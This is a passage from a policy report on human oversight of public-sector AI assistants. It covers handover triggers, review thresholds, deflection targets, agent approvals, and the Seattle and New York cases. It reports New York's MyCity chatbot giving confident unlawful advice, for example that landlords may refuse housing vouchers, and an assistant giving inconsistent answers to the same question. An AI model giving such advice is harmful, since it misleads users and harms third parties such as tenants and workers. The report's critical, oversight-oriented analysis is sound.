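The capacity calculation also leaves out the harm from delay. A refusal might do little harm if it waits a week for review, but a housing message can't wait until Monday. The council should add this harm to c, which could make it better to let the assistant act at once and have an officer review the case afterwards.

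### What the calculation leaves out

It's hard to put a price on a night spent on the street, but the council can avoid choosing an exact figure by calculating the value of L above which review is worth its cost. With the typical reviewer and an AI that misses 1% of emergencies, that value is about £4,000. Councillors and officers who disagree about whether to price a missed emergency at £20,000 or £200,000 would still agree on reviewing these messages. The exact price matters only when it is close to the break-even value. Where people can't agree on any price, the council can set a maximum error rate instead, as in the methods that Franc and colleagues and Cho and Sun describe.

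Legal duties apply whatever the result of the calculation. An EU council may need an officer to decide every refusal even if its software is wrong only once in a thousand cases, and a UK council that automates refusals must still provide the safeguards. If the law requires a review that appears harmful under the formula, the council should improve the reviewers' evidence, time and training until the review does more good than harm.

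An average error rate can also hide harm to a particular group. Suppose 40 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, a rate of 4%, below the 9.2% threshold. If 100 of the refusals went to applicants with several part-time jobs and 22 of those were wrong, the error rate is 22% for that group and 2% for everyone else. The council should review the refusals to applicants with several jobs, even though it would review none based on the overall rate.

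Lonkar recommends reporting results separately for each category so that a large, easy category doesn't dominate the average. Small groups need their own samples. A random audit of 300 refusals would include only about 30 people with several jobs, and if all 30 decisions were correct, the council could conclude only that the group's error rate was probably below about 10%. The same problem arises with disabled applicants or people who write in a second language, and the council needs to look for it to meet its equality duty.

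Losing the same £400 also harms some households more than others. A family with savings can wait for an appeal, but a family without them may fall behind on rent in the first month. A council that uses one value of L for everyone will review too few of the refusals that do the most harm. It could set a higher L where an application already shows rent arrears, so that officers review those refusals first.

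## When should an assistant hand a resident to a member of staff?

An officer can check a draft letter before it goes out, but a public-facing assistant replies within seconds and nobody checks the reply first. The assistant therefore has to recognise during the conversation when a resident needs a member of staff.

A council that accepted the last section's 0.2% threshold for homelessness messages would put up with several hundred unnecessary handovers to catch one real emergency, but very few for questions about bin day.

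### What triggers a handover

#### The resident asks for a person

The software looks for a request to speak to staff, such as "can I talk to someone?", or the resident presses a button. Residents can ask Barnet Council's assistant for a contact-centre adviser at any time during working hours, according to the council's *Ami chatbot*. Lichfield District Council offers the same choice to anyone who doesn't like an answer.

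This trigger fails when residents don't know they can ask for a person or think they are already talking to one. It also fails if the assistant asks for too much information first. Gaul reports in *Residents weigh benefits and concerns of AI assistant for non-emergency calls* that when the sheriff's office in Ozaukee County, Wisconsin, introduced a phone assistant for these calls, some residents worried that it would take longer to reach a person. In a test call, the assistant said it would connect the caller to a dispatcher "as soon as I know what you're calling about".

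Knowing the reason for a call helps the assistant transfer it to the right team. But some callers can't explain their problem, or don't want to describe it to a machine. The assistant could ask for the reason once and then transfer the caller whatever they say.

#### The subject is on a reserved list

A council can list subjects that always go to staff, such as homelessness, safeguarding, debt and appeals. The software has to check every message against the list, because the subject can change during a conversation. It does this either by looking for particular words or by using a model to judge what the message is about.

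An assistant that hands residents over based on a list of words can miss an emergency, and one that uses a broad list of subjects would send staff everyone who asks how to set up a direct debit. It may help to separate general questions from personal ones. The assistant can answer "What counts as homeless?", but it should refer someone who says "I have to be out by Friday" to a housing officer.

Auckland Council lists what its assistant may handle, and the assistant guides people with any other problem to the right web page. This is safer than listing what it may not handle, because the assistant doesn't try to deal with subjects nobody thought of in advance. The protection shrinks as the list grows, though, and Auckland Council's *New AI assistant for fast, easy problem reporting* (2026) announced that more categories would follow within months.

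#### Signs of danger or distress

Snohomish County 911, an emergency call centre in Washington State, uses an assistant called Ava to answer its non-emergency line, while people still answer all 911 calls. Ava went live in late 2024 on the day a severe storm hit, and the line received about 2,500 calls in 48 hours, roughly three times the usual number. Ava flagged 149 of them (6%) as possible emergencies and transferred them to dispatchers, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. One caller's husband, who had a health condition, was stuck in a chair lift between floors.

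That caller probably needed a dispatcher, and might have waited a long time for one on an ordinary phone line that day. But the 6% figure doesn't show how accurate the system was. To measure that, the centre would have to check how many of the 149 calls were real emergencies, and how many of the other 2,350 or so were.

In an example from KIRO 7 (2026), a similar assistant at Kitsap 911, also in Washington, flags a caller who thinks they are following a drunk driver. The caller hasn't called it an emergency, so the assistant must be responding to the situation described.

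Phone systems can also use sound. The operations manager in Brown County, Wisconsin, which introduced its assistant in October 2026, said that it detects frustration and worrying background noise (Goska, *Brown County dispatch employs AI to answer non-emergency calls*). Dispatchers there monitor all the assistant's calls live.

Tone can mislead, however. Someone whose violent partner is in the room may speak calmly, and a system may misjudge people with a speech impairment or an unfamiliar accent. A Seattle city technology officer warned the Fire Department that using AI on medical 911 calls would pose equity risks, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*.

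An AI system's errors matter less when a member of staff is already on the call. Bath and North East Somerset Council's *Use AI technologies* describes software that, during some calls, shows contact-centre advisers cues about the caller's mood, which they can use or ignore.

#### Repeated failure

The software can count how often a resident rephrases a question, gets no answer or clicks "thumbs down", and hand the resident to staff after, say, two failures. SNO911's *Aurelian Primer* (2024), which the Snohomish centre wrote before the launch, said that when Ava couldn't fully deal with a call, it would tell the caller that someone from the team would follow up.

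A rule that hands residents to staff after three failures would miss wrong answers that sound right, because those residents leave satisfied. Chatbots also fail some residents more often than others. City auditors found that MyCity, New York's chatbot, gave no useful answer about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but a detailed one for a "5 year old kid". They warned that this could disproportionately affect people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language. The rule would make these residents wait longest for help.

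#### Low confidence or no source

Many assistants search a set of approved pages and give the relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. If the search finds nothing suitable, the assistant can say so. The assistant used by the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about English councils, replies "I don't know" in these cases. The Ombudsman's *LGSCO Chatbot* reports tests of this behaviour before launch.

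An assistant that hands residents to staff when it finds no source may still answer from the wrong page. Auckland warns users in its terms of use that its website contains some historic content, which the assistant may make easier to find. If the assistant found an old fees page, it would have a source and wouldn't hand the resident over.

An assistant that answers "I don't know" has handed the resident over only if it also connects them to a person or gives them a phone number. The Ombudsman's staff review unanswered questions every week, which improves later answers but comes too late for the person who asked.

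#### The next step would change something

The easiest handover trigger to detect is an assistant's attempt to change a record, a payment or an entitlement, because the software doesn't have to understand the resident. For example, an assistant can change a payment only by sending an instruction to the council's payment system, and the council can set that system to reject the instruction until a member of staff approves it. This block works even if the assistant has misunderstood the whole conversation, but it doesn't help residents who get a wrong answer or whose assistant should have acted and didn't.

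### Tools that "do not make decisions"

The four services below describe human review very differently.

| Service | What it does | How a resident reaches staff | What its operator says about review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auckland's reporting assistant | Collects details of a problem and sends them to staff | Existing contact routes, with urgent problems directed to an emergency contact | It "does not make decisions, enforce rules or take action" |
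| Leeds's money information chatbot (2025 pilot) | Answers questions from a council website about debt, benefits and housing | A phone number at the start, and helplines if it detects distress | The user decides whether an answer is satisfactory, and staff review transcripts during the pilot |
| The Ombudsman's assistant | Explains how to complain and which complaints the Ombudsman can consider | Existing contact routes | Staff monitor it daily, but appeals are "N/A. The chatbot does not make decisions" |
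| Snohomish's phone assistant | Takes non-emergency calls | Transfers emergencies and anyone who asks for a person | A dispatcher reviews the call and follows up if needed |

The Ombudsman's answer about appeals is correct but incomplete. The assistant doesn't reject complaints, and someone it advises against complaining can still complain and have a person review the case. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Introducing the new virtual assistant* also promises that a real person will make every decision on a complaint.

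Many public bodies, including Lichfield and Barnet, give similar assurances. DSIT, the UK's technology department, gives one in *GOV.UK Chat* about an assistant that answers questions from government guidance. The law supports the distinction.

But advice can have the same effect as a decision. If the Ombudsman's assistant wrongly tells a resident that the Ombudsman can't look at their complaint, the resident may give up, leaving no complaint for a person to review.

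Leeds City Council also relies on users. Its *Money Information Centre Chatbot* says the chatbot wasn't designed to pass people to staff, and that users decide whether it has answered their question. Someone who has never heard of a benefit can't tell that the chatbot should have mentioned it. In tests, 17% of answers scored below three out of five for quality.

Leeds limited the risk. The chatbot used only the council's money information website and didn't give financial advice. Its opening message told people to call 999 in an emergency and gave the council's phone number. Still, it mostly covered subjects that other councils might reserve for staff, and it gave people in distress a helpline number instead of passing them to an officer.

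### What MyCity's errors show

New York's MyCity chatbot, launched in 2023, made no decisions about the business owners who used it. But The Markup's *NYC's AI chatbot tells businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that it gave wrong advice about housing, keeping workers' tips and refusing cash. For example, it suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers.

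Leaving users to judge the answers doesn't work when the people harmed aren't the users. An owner who followed the advice on tips would have broken the law, and the workers would have lost the money. The workers weren't part of the conversation, so they couldn't ask for a person or click "thumbs down". The owner had little reason to do either, because the advice was welcome.

Most of the triggers above would have missed these errors too, because the owner wasn't in distress and didn't have to ask twice, and the chatbot didn't seem unsure. A reserved list that included employment and tenancy law would have caught them. A lawyer reading a sample of answers would also have caught them, though that is a check on the service rather than a handover.

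The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and seemed to limit what the chatbot would discuss, but in March 2025 it expanded the chatbot to cover city services generally. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that problems remained. The chatbot failed to answer 23 of the 48 questions it should have answered, including one about how to apply for childcare. When auditors asked about business waste, it said it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked the same question again.

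The city's technology office claimed that over 95% of the chatbot's generated answers were accurate. The auditors objected that this figure left out some of the questions people asked. Counting all of them put accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. People asked about 1,100 questions a month, so roughly 80 to 170 of those wouldn't have received an accurate answer.

The auditors and the office also disagreed about feedback. Only 70 people rated an answer in July and August, and 50 of the ratings were negative. The auditors reported this as 71% dissatisfied, while the office divided the complaints by all answers and got about 2%. Neither figure shows how often the chatbot was wrong, because people who rate answers aren't typical, and the others may have been satisfied, been misled or left the chat.

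In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it had cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The removal came 22 months after the first reports of unlawful advice, and after an election and a budget gap.

A public body can't have a person check every answer an assistant gives from a public website, and residents who search the site themselves also find old pages and misread them. An assistant that "does not make decisions" can therefore reasonably go without an appeals process, but the public body should still state who checks the answers, how often, and what happens when one is wrong.

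Even when staff find a wrong answer, they may have difficulty correcting it. The Ombudsman doesn't ask users for personal details and deletes chats after a month, which protects people's privacy but means it usually couldn't contact someone to correct the advice. When a question concerns a deadline or a right, an assistant could offer to take a phone number or email address and explain that the council will use it only for corrections.

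### How the handover works

#### Passing on the conversation

At Snohomish, staff receive a "card" with the details of each non-emergency call and a full transcript, and can copy the details into the dispatch system. Dispatchers in Brown County get a transcript when the assistant transfers a caller. Without one, a resident who has just told the assistant that their partner locked them out would have to explain it again to the dispatcher.

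Staff may not have time to read a long transcript while someone waits, so the assistant should put the reason for the handover, such as "says she can't go home tonight", at the top of the transcript. This summary can be wrong, so the staff member should ask the resident to confirm the most important facts, starting with where they are and whether it's safe to call them back.

How the transfer happens matters too. Kitsap's assistant asks the caller to stay on the line while it transfers them, or to hang up and dial 911. Leeds's chatbot gave people a number to call, which helps, but someone with no phone credit, or with an abusive partner listening, may not be able to use it. In a web chat, the assistant could keep the conversation open until a named officer joins.

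#### Waiting for a person

Snohomish County callers used to wait 10 to 15 minutes on the non-emergency line, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. The same dispatchers also took 911 calls. An AI assistant, Ava, now answers the non-emergency line at once, which should leave dispatchers more time for the callers it transfers.

That benefit disappears if the organisation cuts staff too far. Suppose a contact centre takes 60 calls an hour, averaging six minutes each, which keeps six advisers busy. An assistant then resolves half of them. The remaining 30 are harder and take nine minutes each, so the centre still needs four and a half advisers. If it keeps only three, they can answer 20 calls an hour, and the queue grows by 10 callers every hour.

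Urgent handovers need to go ahead of others. The assistant should tell the resident how long the wait is, and offer a callback if the matter isn't urgent and the wait is more than a few minutes.

#### What happens at night

Derby's assistants work all day and night, but residents can speak to a human adviser only during normal office hours, according to Derby City Council's *Council's digital helpers mark three years of success*. Barnet has the same restriction. An office that opens 40 hours a week is closed for about three-quarters of the week, and a resident who asks for a person during that time may not reach anyone.

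Snohomish avoids this problem because an emergency call centre always has dispatchers on duty. A council is unlikely to staff its whole contact centre overnight, but it can route the most urgent subjects to an on-call officer and take a message for the rest. The assistant needs to know the time and say honestly when someone will reply. "Someone will be in touch" isn't enough for a resident who has nowhere to sleep or whose appeal deadline is tomorrow.

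#### People who can't use the tool

Auckland's assistant can understand other languages but replies only in English. Leeds's chatbot took written questions in English. Derby's covers nine community languages, each with its own phone number, and Kitsap's speaks 35. A council that offers an assistant in Urdu also needs staff or interpreters who can take over in Urdu, and a translated transcript for the officer.

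Auckland tested its assistant with 1,000 residents, chosen to reflect the city's diversity, and reported that it worked well for people with access needs. Both Auckland and the Ombudsman say their other contact routes remain open, but those routes help only if somebody answers them. Some residents will never manage with the assistant, and they should be able to reach a person without trying it first.

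### When keeping people away from staff becomes a target

Councils often judge an assistant by its "deflection rate", the share of contacts that never reach staff. According to Derby's slides for the Local Government Association, the council's original business case assumed a rate of 21%, and the rate had reached 43%. An official told councillors in 2023 that deflection meant either dealing with the enquiry fully or sending the person to another channel, such as the website. Derby News' *Council's Darcie/Ali digital talker deflects 42% of callers with questionable answers* (2024) objected that callers who hung up without an answer might also be counted.

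Derby now reports that its Darcie assistant resolves 54% of enquiries without staff and Ali, which answers housing enquiries, resolves 44%. Of the residents who gave feedback on Darcie, 77% were positive, according to *Derby City Council Mark Three Years of AI Success within Contact Centre*. *Council's AI helpers only resolve half of cases* notes that the overall rate has hardly changed in three years. This may be a good sign, because the rate would probably have risen if Derby were making it steadily harder to reach a person.

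A target for the share of contacts that end without staff gives a council a reason to make staff harder to reach. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 contacts, of which 540 end without staff. In 500 of these the resident got what they needed, and in 40 they gave up. The council then adds another question before each transfer, and 30 more people give up. The reported rate rises from 54% to 57%, although no more residents have been helped. A manager under pressure could also raise the rate by moving the phone number to another page or by requiring stronger signs of distress before a transfer.

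The Ombudsman's main measures of success involve its assistant handling enquiries without an adviser. One is a fall in "premature" complaints, which reach the Ombudsman too early. A fall could mean that people now understand the process, but it could also mean that the assistant is turning away people with valid complaints.

Snohomish and Auckland say they aren't using their assistants to cut jobs. Auckland Council's *Council AI Chatbot* (2026), a reply to an information request, put the investment at about $1 million and said the council hadn't attributed any job reductions to the assistant. An organisation that doesn't have to show savings has less reason to discourage handovers, though it may still want to report good figures.

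A council could count an enquiry as resolved only if the resident doesn't contact it again about the same thing within, say, two weeks. It could also measure how many people leave after asking for a person, and how many conversations should have gone to staff but didn't. These missed handovers are the most useful thing to measure and the hardest to find. If one in 500 conversations that stayed with the assistant was a missed emergency, a random sample of 300 would have about a 55% chance of containing none. Staff should also search the transcripts for signs such as changed locks, eviction dates or having nowhere to go, and read every conversation they find.

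### When the assistant can act

An AI agent can do harm directly, while an assistant that only answers questions can do harm only if somebody relies on the answer. The ICO's call for evidence on agents contained 45 questions and closed on 20 November 2026 after six weeks, according to The National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026).

According to Legal 500, the ICO expects organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to set approval thresholds proportionate to what the agent can do with personal data. It cites approaches such as giving an agent access only to what it needs and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. It also suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. It accepts that extra notices and approval steps may slow people down, and thinks this may be necessary.

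These expectations are not detailed rules. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027, according to *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026). Its remit is personal data, so the guidance may not help a council decide whether an assistant can send out a second bin lorry.

#### What can the council undo?

Staff approval matters most for actions that the council can't reverse. An action should count as reversible only if undoing it would put the resident back where they started. An officer can correct a resident's bank details in a minute, but the month's housing payment may already have gone to someone else.

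The council can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. It could wait two days before using new bank details and message the phone number already on file, so that the real resident can object. A delay is no use when the resident needs help at once.

#### Who should confirm?

Residents can confirm facts they know, such as which street the bin is in or how to spell their name, but not whether the assistant has applied the council tax rules correctly. People who want to finish a form will also often click "yes" without reading. The person typing may not be the resident. Auckland lets people report graffiti without an account, which is sensible because a false report wastes one visit, but the same approach would let an abusive former partner change the address on a tenancy.

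Staff should confirm actions that depend on a rule or a judgement, or that could do lasting harm to someone. But if the council asks them to confirm too many trivial actions, they will start approving everything.

| Action | Can the council undo it? | Who confirms before it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Log a missed bin | Yes, easily | The resident checks the address |
| Book a second collection | Yes, until the lorry leaves | The resident, with a daily limit on bookings |
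| Change a resident's phone number | Only partly, as messages may go to the wrong person | The resident, after proving who they are |
| Change the bank details for a payment | Not after the money leaves | The resident, followed by a delay, with staff checking anything unusual |
| Book a hotel room for tonight | The council may lose the cost of one night | Staff, or nobody if no officer answers in time |
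| End a council tax reduction | Only partly, as arrears and stress may follow | Staff, every time |

The hotel room is an exception because waiting does more harm than a mistaken booking. A council could let an assistant grant temporary help but require an officer to make any refusal. A UK council would probably still have to offer the legal safeguards when the assistant granted help.

Individual confirmations also don't catch an error that repeats. Malcolm warns that an agent acting by itself can magnify mistakes. An agent that misunderstands one request in 200 and handles 1,000 overnight would make about five wrong changes. If a supplier's update made it misread every form, all 1,000 changes could be wrong. The council could have the agent stop after 50 changes of the same kind until someone has checked a few of them.

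### A sample escalation table

The table applies these triggers to the four cases from the start of this report. The response times are examples, and a council should publish only times it has the staff to meet.

| Case | What the assistant may do alone | What triggers a handover | Who takes over, and when | If the office is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about bin day | Answer from the current timetable and link to it | The resident asks for a person, the assistant finds no current source, or two answers fail | Contact centre, in the normal queue | Take a message for the next working day |
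| Report of a missed bin | Ask for the address, read it back and log the report | A third missed collection in two months, medical waste, or a resident who can't move the bin | Waste team, the same working day | Log the report and mark it for the morning |
| Refusal of a council tax reduction | Explain the letter and the ways to challenge it, and record a request for review | The resident disputes the decision, or mentions bailiffs, rent arrears or a bereavement | An officer who can change the decision, within two working days, or the same day if bailiffs are due | Record the time of the request, send a receipt and give the deadline for an appeal |
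| Resident homeless tonight | Ask where they are, whether they are safe and how to reach them | Any sign that the resident may have nowhere to sleep, in any conversation | Housing officer, within five minutes, with the chat or call kept open | On-call housing officer, or 999 if the resident is in immediate danger |

In the council tax case, the assistant shouldn't predict whether a challenge will succeed. A resident told they have little chance may not try, and the council would then have turned them away without an officer seeing the payslips. The receipt matters because the resident may need to prove later that they asked in time.

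In the homelessness case, the assistant should ask its three questions and hand the resident to an officer even if some go unanswered. Explaining the eligibility rules at this point could put the resident off, and the officer can explain them later.

Staff can test the last row before launch by writing the message in the ways residents might. One version could come from someone sleeping in a car and another from a teenager whose parents have thrown them out. Another could be in Polish or have half the words misspelled. Staff should send some of these through the bins and parking pages, and at least one at two in the morning to check whether anyone answers the on-call phone.

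## What should elected councillors decide instead of staff?

An AI assistant can pass a homeless resident to a housing officer at two in the morning only if the council pays an officer to be on call. The contact centre's manager probably can't promise that, because councillors set the budget. Councillors also set the rules residents have to meet and, at least in principle, decide whether software should help apply them.

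In practice, staff often make this last choice. Seattle's Fire Department used AI on live emergency medical calls for more than two years before a city council committee publicly questioned it. A dispatcher made the final decision on every call, so the department could say that a person was in control. But no dispatcher had chosen to bring in the AI, and none could find out what happened to the callers it helped to divert.

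### Who holds power in a council?

In England, the full council approves the budget and the main policies. Most councils leave many other decisions to a leader and a small cabinet of councillors, while some use committees. Councillors outside the cabinet sit on scrutiny committees, which can ask the cabinet to reconsider a decision before staff carry it out. Each council has a scheme of delegation, which lists what staff can decide themselves.

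A council tax reduction involves several of these levels. The full council has to approve the scheme, including any income limit, and an officer applies it to each household. A manager with delegated power to sign contracts up to a certain value may then buy software to help the officer. If the contract is below that value, the software can change how the council treats thousands of households without any councillor voting on it.

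### Can a council delegate decisions to software?

The Local Government Act 1972 lets councils in England and Wales delegate their functions to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council. The list doesn't include software, so on a strict reading a council can't let AI refuse a reduction by itself, even if it provides every safeguard that data protection law requires. The UK relaxed its data protection rules on automated decisions in February 2026, but that didn't itself give councils a power to delegate decisions to a machine.

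Parliament has granted such a power elsewhere. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions for the minister, as long as an officer is responsible for operating it. In 2017 a tax tribunal cancelled a late-filing penalty because the law required an officer to impose it and a computer had done so. Other rulings went in favour of HM Revenue and Customs, and in 2020 Parliament settled the matter by letting the department use computers for work that tax law assigns to its officers. The 1972 Act has no equivalent clause.

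The opposing argument, that the officer still decides and the software is only a tool like a calculator, is convincing when the software only applies a limit set by people. As with the ICO's definition of a decision, it is much weaker when the software makes a judgement about the applicant. A council that wants to automate refusals should take legal advice first, and its scheme of delegation should at least name the officer who answers for the software.

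Swedish municipal boards, whose members are politicians, could once delegate decisions only to their own members or to employees. A 2022 amendment to the Local Government Act allowed boards to have decisions made automatically, so the politicians can now choose which kinds of case to hand to software, subject to some exceptions.

Both sets of rules are about software that makes decisions and contain little about software that gives advice, which is how Seattle describes the AI on its emergency calls.

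### AI on Seattle's emergency calls

Seattle's Fire Department began working with Corti, a Danish company, before the pandemic. Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that the company first tested whether its software could detect cardiac arrest from calls. Danish research had found the software faster than dispatchers at this but more prone to false alarms. The city and Corti signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019, and the department used the AI to check completed calls because staff could review only a few of them.

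That same year, the city technology officer who warned the department about equity risks also recommended ways to reduce them, including a plan to share details with the public. The recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle. The officer's memo covered possible bias related to accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026).

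#### The nurse line

In February 2022 Seattle opened a nurse line for callers with minor problems. Seattle Fire Department (2022) said a nurse licensed in Washington State would assess each caller and suggest self-care, a video appointment, a clinic or, if needed, a hospital. The nurses work at a call centre in Texas for the parent company of American Medical Response, the city's ambulance contractor. They sometimes order the caller a ride-share car instead of an ambulance, according to Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance*.

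Callers on the nurse line can still get an ambulance, but the city's response-time standards don't apply to it (Beekman, *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight*). The contractor therefore avoids a possible late penalty each time a call is diverted to the line. Under the city's contract, ambulances that take more than 11.5 minutes count as late, and penalties for late ambulances came to $1.4 million in 2022 (Steen, 2026, *Gun violence "crisis" prompts Public Safety Committee to recommend $418,000 consultant*).

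In 2022 a retired woman named Pamela Hogan called 911, was put through to the nurse line and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance. She never got care and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate is suing. The department wasn't yet using AI on live calls, so the software played no part in her case, but the same relaxed ambulance standards still apply to callers the software suggests diverting.

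#### Prompts during the call

The department turned on live prompts in December 2023. According to Seattle IT's *Artificial Intelligence Usage Report* (2026), the software analyses the first 30 seconds of a call and flags the call if it rates it as minor. The report describes the flag as "a visual cue only". Dispatchers can ignore it without penalty.

In 2024 a Corti news release quoted the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, crediting the technology with a 50% rise in calls sent to the nurse line. The department told Beekman this May that the true figure was 32%. Sayre said last year that the prompts hadn't made dispatchers more consistent with each other, as he had hoped. He still judged that the system worked and wanted to extend it to more serious calls.

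The department didn't tell callers about the AI, publish a notice on its website or put the system through a public review. It doesn't measure whether the prompts help callers. It pays Corti about $260,000 a year but couldn't give Beekman a detailed account of the spending.

#### What councillors could have known

In autumn 2025 the council requested quarterly reports on the city's use of AI, and the first arrived on 1 April 2026. Its main text described Corti as a police pilot for "non-emergency calls". An appendix listed Corti as a tool that the police, the Fire Department and a third department were currently using, that had been in place since 2019, and that flagged 911 calls for the nurse line. To notice the contradiction, a councillor would have had to compare the main text with one row in a list of 22 active tools, including Grammarly. The Urbanist's account of the city's 2025 AI plan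 had also described Corti as a tool that had been tested on non-emergency calls.

Seattle's surveillance ordinance, which requires the city to review and approve technologies that meet its definition of surveillance, could have brought the system to councillors. In 2022 the city auditor published a review under the ordinance of the department's dispatch software, which recommends what type of unit to send (Garcia and Jones (2022), in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*). The AI that suggests when not to send an ambulance straight away never went through this process. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman, "I don't know how you escape a surveillance review".

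In Seattle, staff decide whether the surveillance ordinance applies to a technology. In the last quarter of 2025, the city's privacy office reviewed 69 technologies and projects and classed two as surveillance, both exempt, according to Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Determination Report*. Even if all those classifications were right, a law that sends councillors only surveillance technology won't send them a tool that staff class as decision support, however much it affects residents.

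#### The September hearing

The council's public safety committee discussed the matter on 8 September 2026, three months after Beekman's article. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told members that the department had too few units for a rapidly rising number of calls, and that the tool was meant to help (KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026)). He confirmed that dispatchers make the final decision but admitted that the department didn't track calls after transferring them.

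Steen reports that an estimated 9,000 calls had gone to the contractor with no data on what happened next. Members asked for tracking data in the next contract, and the department's representative agreed to look at this at renewal. Officials were also considering tracking ambulance waits, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026).

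The 2019 memo became public in November, and experts urged the city to suspend the prompts until it completed a public evaluation. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary made partly with AI tools, reports that UW Medicine is evaluating the system and that the mayor's office has promised an update on all city AI in early 2027. According to GeekWire, the mayor's office had already said it would write a public framework for AI and reassess older uses.

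The city can be open about AI when it chooses. In August the Seattle Fire Department published its *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) for another Corti product, which transcribes what paramedics and patients say. Paramedics must tell patients about it, and patients can refuse. The transcription tool has therefore received more public scrutiny than the tool that influences whether an ambulance comes.

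### Why a dispatcher on every call wasn't enough

At the hearing, councillor Rob Saka said that "humans must be in the loop". Seattle already met that standard, because a dispatcher decides every call. A dispatcher couldn't solve the remaining problems during a call.

The most serious problem is that nobody finds out when a diversion was wrong. A dispatcher who sends a caller with stomach pain to the nurse line won't learn whether it was indigestion or a burst appendix. Without knowing the outcomes, the department can't estimate how often the prompts are wrong or how often dispatchers correct them, and dispatchers can't improve with experience.

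Staff could find out by following up a random sample of the 9,000 calls. If they checked 300 and found no serious harm, the true rate would probably be below about 1%. That could still be as many as 90 callers, so the city might want to check more.

As Beekman describes them, the prompts also appear only when the software flags a call for the nurse line. They may lead a dispatcher to reconsider sending an ambulance, but they don't warn one who is about to divert a caller by mistake. This could explain the 32% rise. The rise may be an improvement if dispatchers used to send ambulances to people who didn't need them, and Corti says it was in line with the department's protocols. But nobody can tell whether it was an improvement without knowing what happened to the extra callers.

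Dispatchers can refuse to divert a caller, but they can't renegotiate the contract, so managers and contractors determine how much harm a mistake can do. The city made a wrong diversion more dangerous when it exempted nurse-line ambulances from its time standards.

A dispatcher is also unlikely to notice unequal treatment, the risk raised in the 2019 memo. As in Amsterdam, the pattern appears only when someone compares many cases.

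In partial defence of the city, dispatchers were diverting calls before the AI arrived, so the failure to track them began with the nurse line. Sending a nurse-line caller to a clinic may also free an ambulance for someone whose heart has stopped. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Beekman that it wasn't clear whether the system was good or bad. That uncertainty is a good reason to involve councillors, who could have required the department to collect evidence before it started using the system.

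### Lewisham and Amsterdam

Councillors may hear little about AI even when their council has a policy on it. Stein (2026) reports in *Hi, how can I help?* that all staff at Lewisham Council in south London have Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and that the council has several other AI projects. It has a policy covering human oversight but refused to release it. An internal IT group approves new projects, and the functions that run AI governance also monitor whether staff follow the policy. No committee oversees AI, and staff don't report on it to councillors.

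Councillors discussed residents' use of AI at a scrutiny meeting in July. Officers told them that residents were sending more enquiries, and longer ones full of legal references, but the councillors didn't hear how the roughly 500 officers who help deal with complaints and enquiries use AI to reply.

Stein doesn't report any harm, and a council doesn't need a public vote before an officer tidies up a letter with Copilot. But councillors can't tell whether Lewisham's other projects are equally harmless. Neighbouring Southwark has published its policy and reported its progress to the last four meetings of a technology service it shares with Lewisham and Brent. Southwark's councillors therefore know what to ask about, even if the council's monthly steering group consists entirely of staff.

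Amsterdam found bias in its welfare-fraud system during a three-month trial. Officials could stop the project because they had trial results to measure and the city didn't yet depend on the tool. New York kept its MyCity chatbot for 22 months after reporters found it giving unlawful advice. Seattle IT defines a pilot as "time bound", but it still called Corti a pilot in its main text after more than two years of live prompts.

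### What should require a councillors' vote?

Councillors would soon stop paying attention if they had to approve every tool. Seattle's 22 tools included image editors and a program for making training videos. A vote makes sense when a system could do serious harm, or when the terms on which councillors approved it no longer hold. The cases above suggest five triggers for a vote.

The clearest case for a council decision is the first use of AI in a high-stakes service, such as emergency calls, homelessness, child protection or benefits. The rule should depend on what could happen to the resident. Staff can too easily apply labels such as "pilot" or "decision support" to a system that does much more, and a cheap system could fall below a spending limit.

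Councillors should also vote on any change in what a system does, including what it may do without a person. In Seattle, the crucial change came in December 2023, when software that had checked completed calls began to influence live ones. Approval in 2019 wouldn't have settled whether that was acceptable. Extending the prompts to more serious calls, as Sayre wants, should also need a vote, as should letting an assistant that drafts council tax refusals send them.

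Another trigger is an error rate above a level that councillors have set in advance. Suppose they accept serious errors in up to 1% of diverted calls, and staff follow up a random sample of 400 each quarter. A system exactly at the limit would average four serious errors per sample. If the trigger is eight or more, that system would set it off by chance about once every 20 quarters. A system with a 3% serious error rate would set it off about nine times in ten.

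Complaints can serve as an extra warning, but they can't replace a limit on the error rate. Seattle's callers couldn't complain about an AI they hadn't heard of, and someone who waits hours for an ambulance is more likely to blame the ambulance service. If staff can't report the error rate, councillors should treat the limit as exceeded. Otherwise, councils with the worst records will vote least often.

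Evidence of unequal treatment should trigger a council vote even if the overall error rate is acceptable, as it might well have been in Amsterdam. Staff need to measure results for each group to find such evidence. Councillors should also receive any credible warning made before launch, like the 2019 memo, along with the department's answer.

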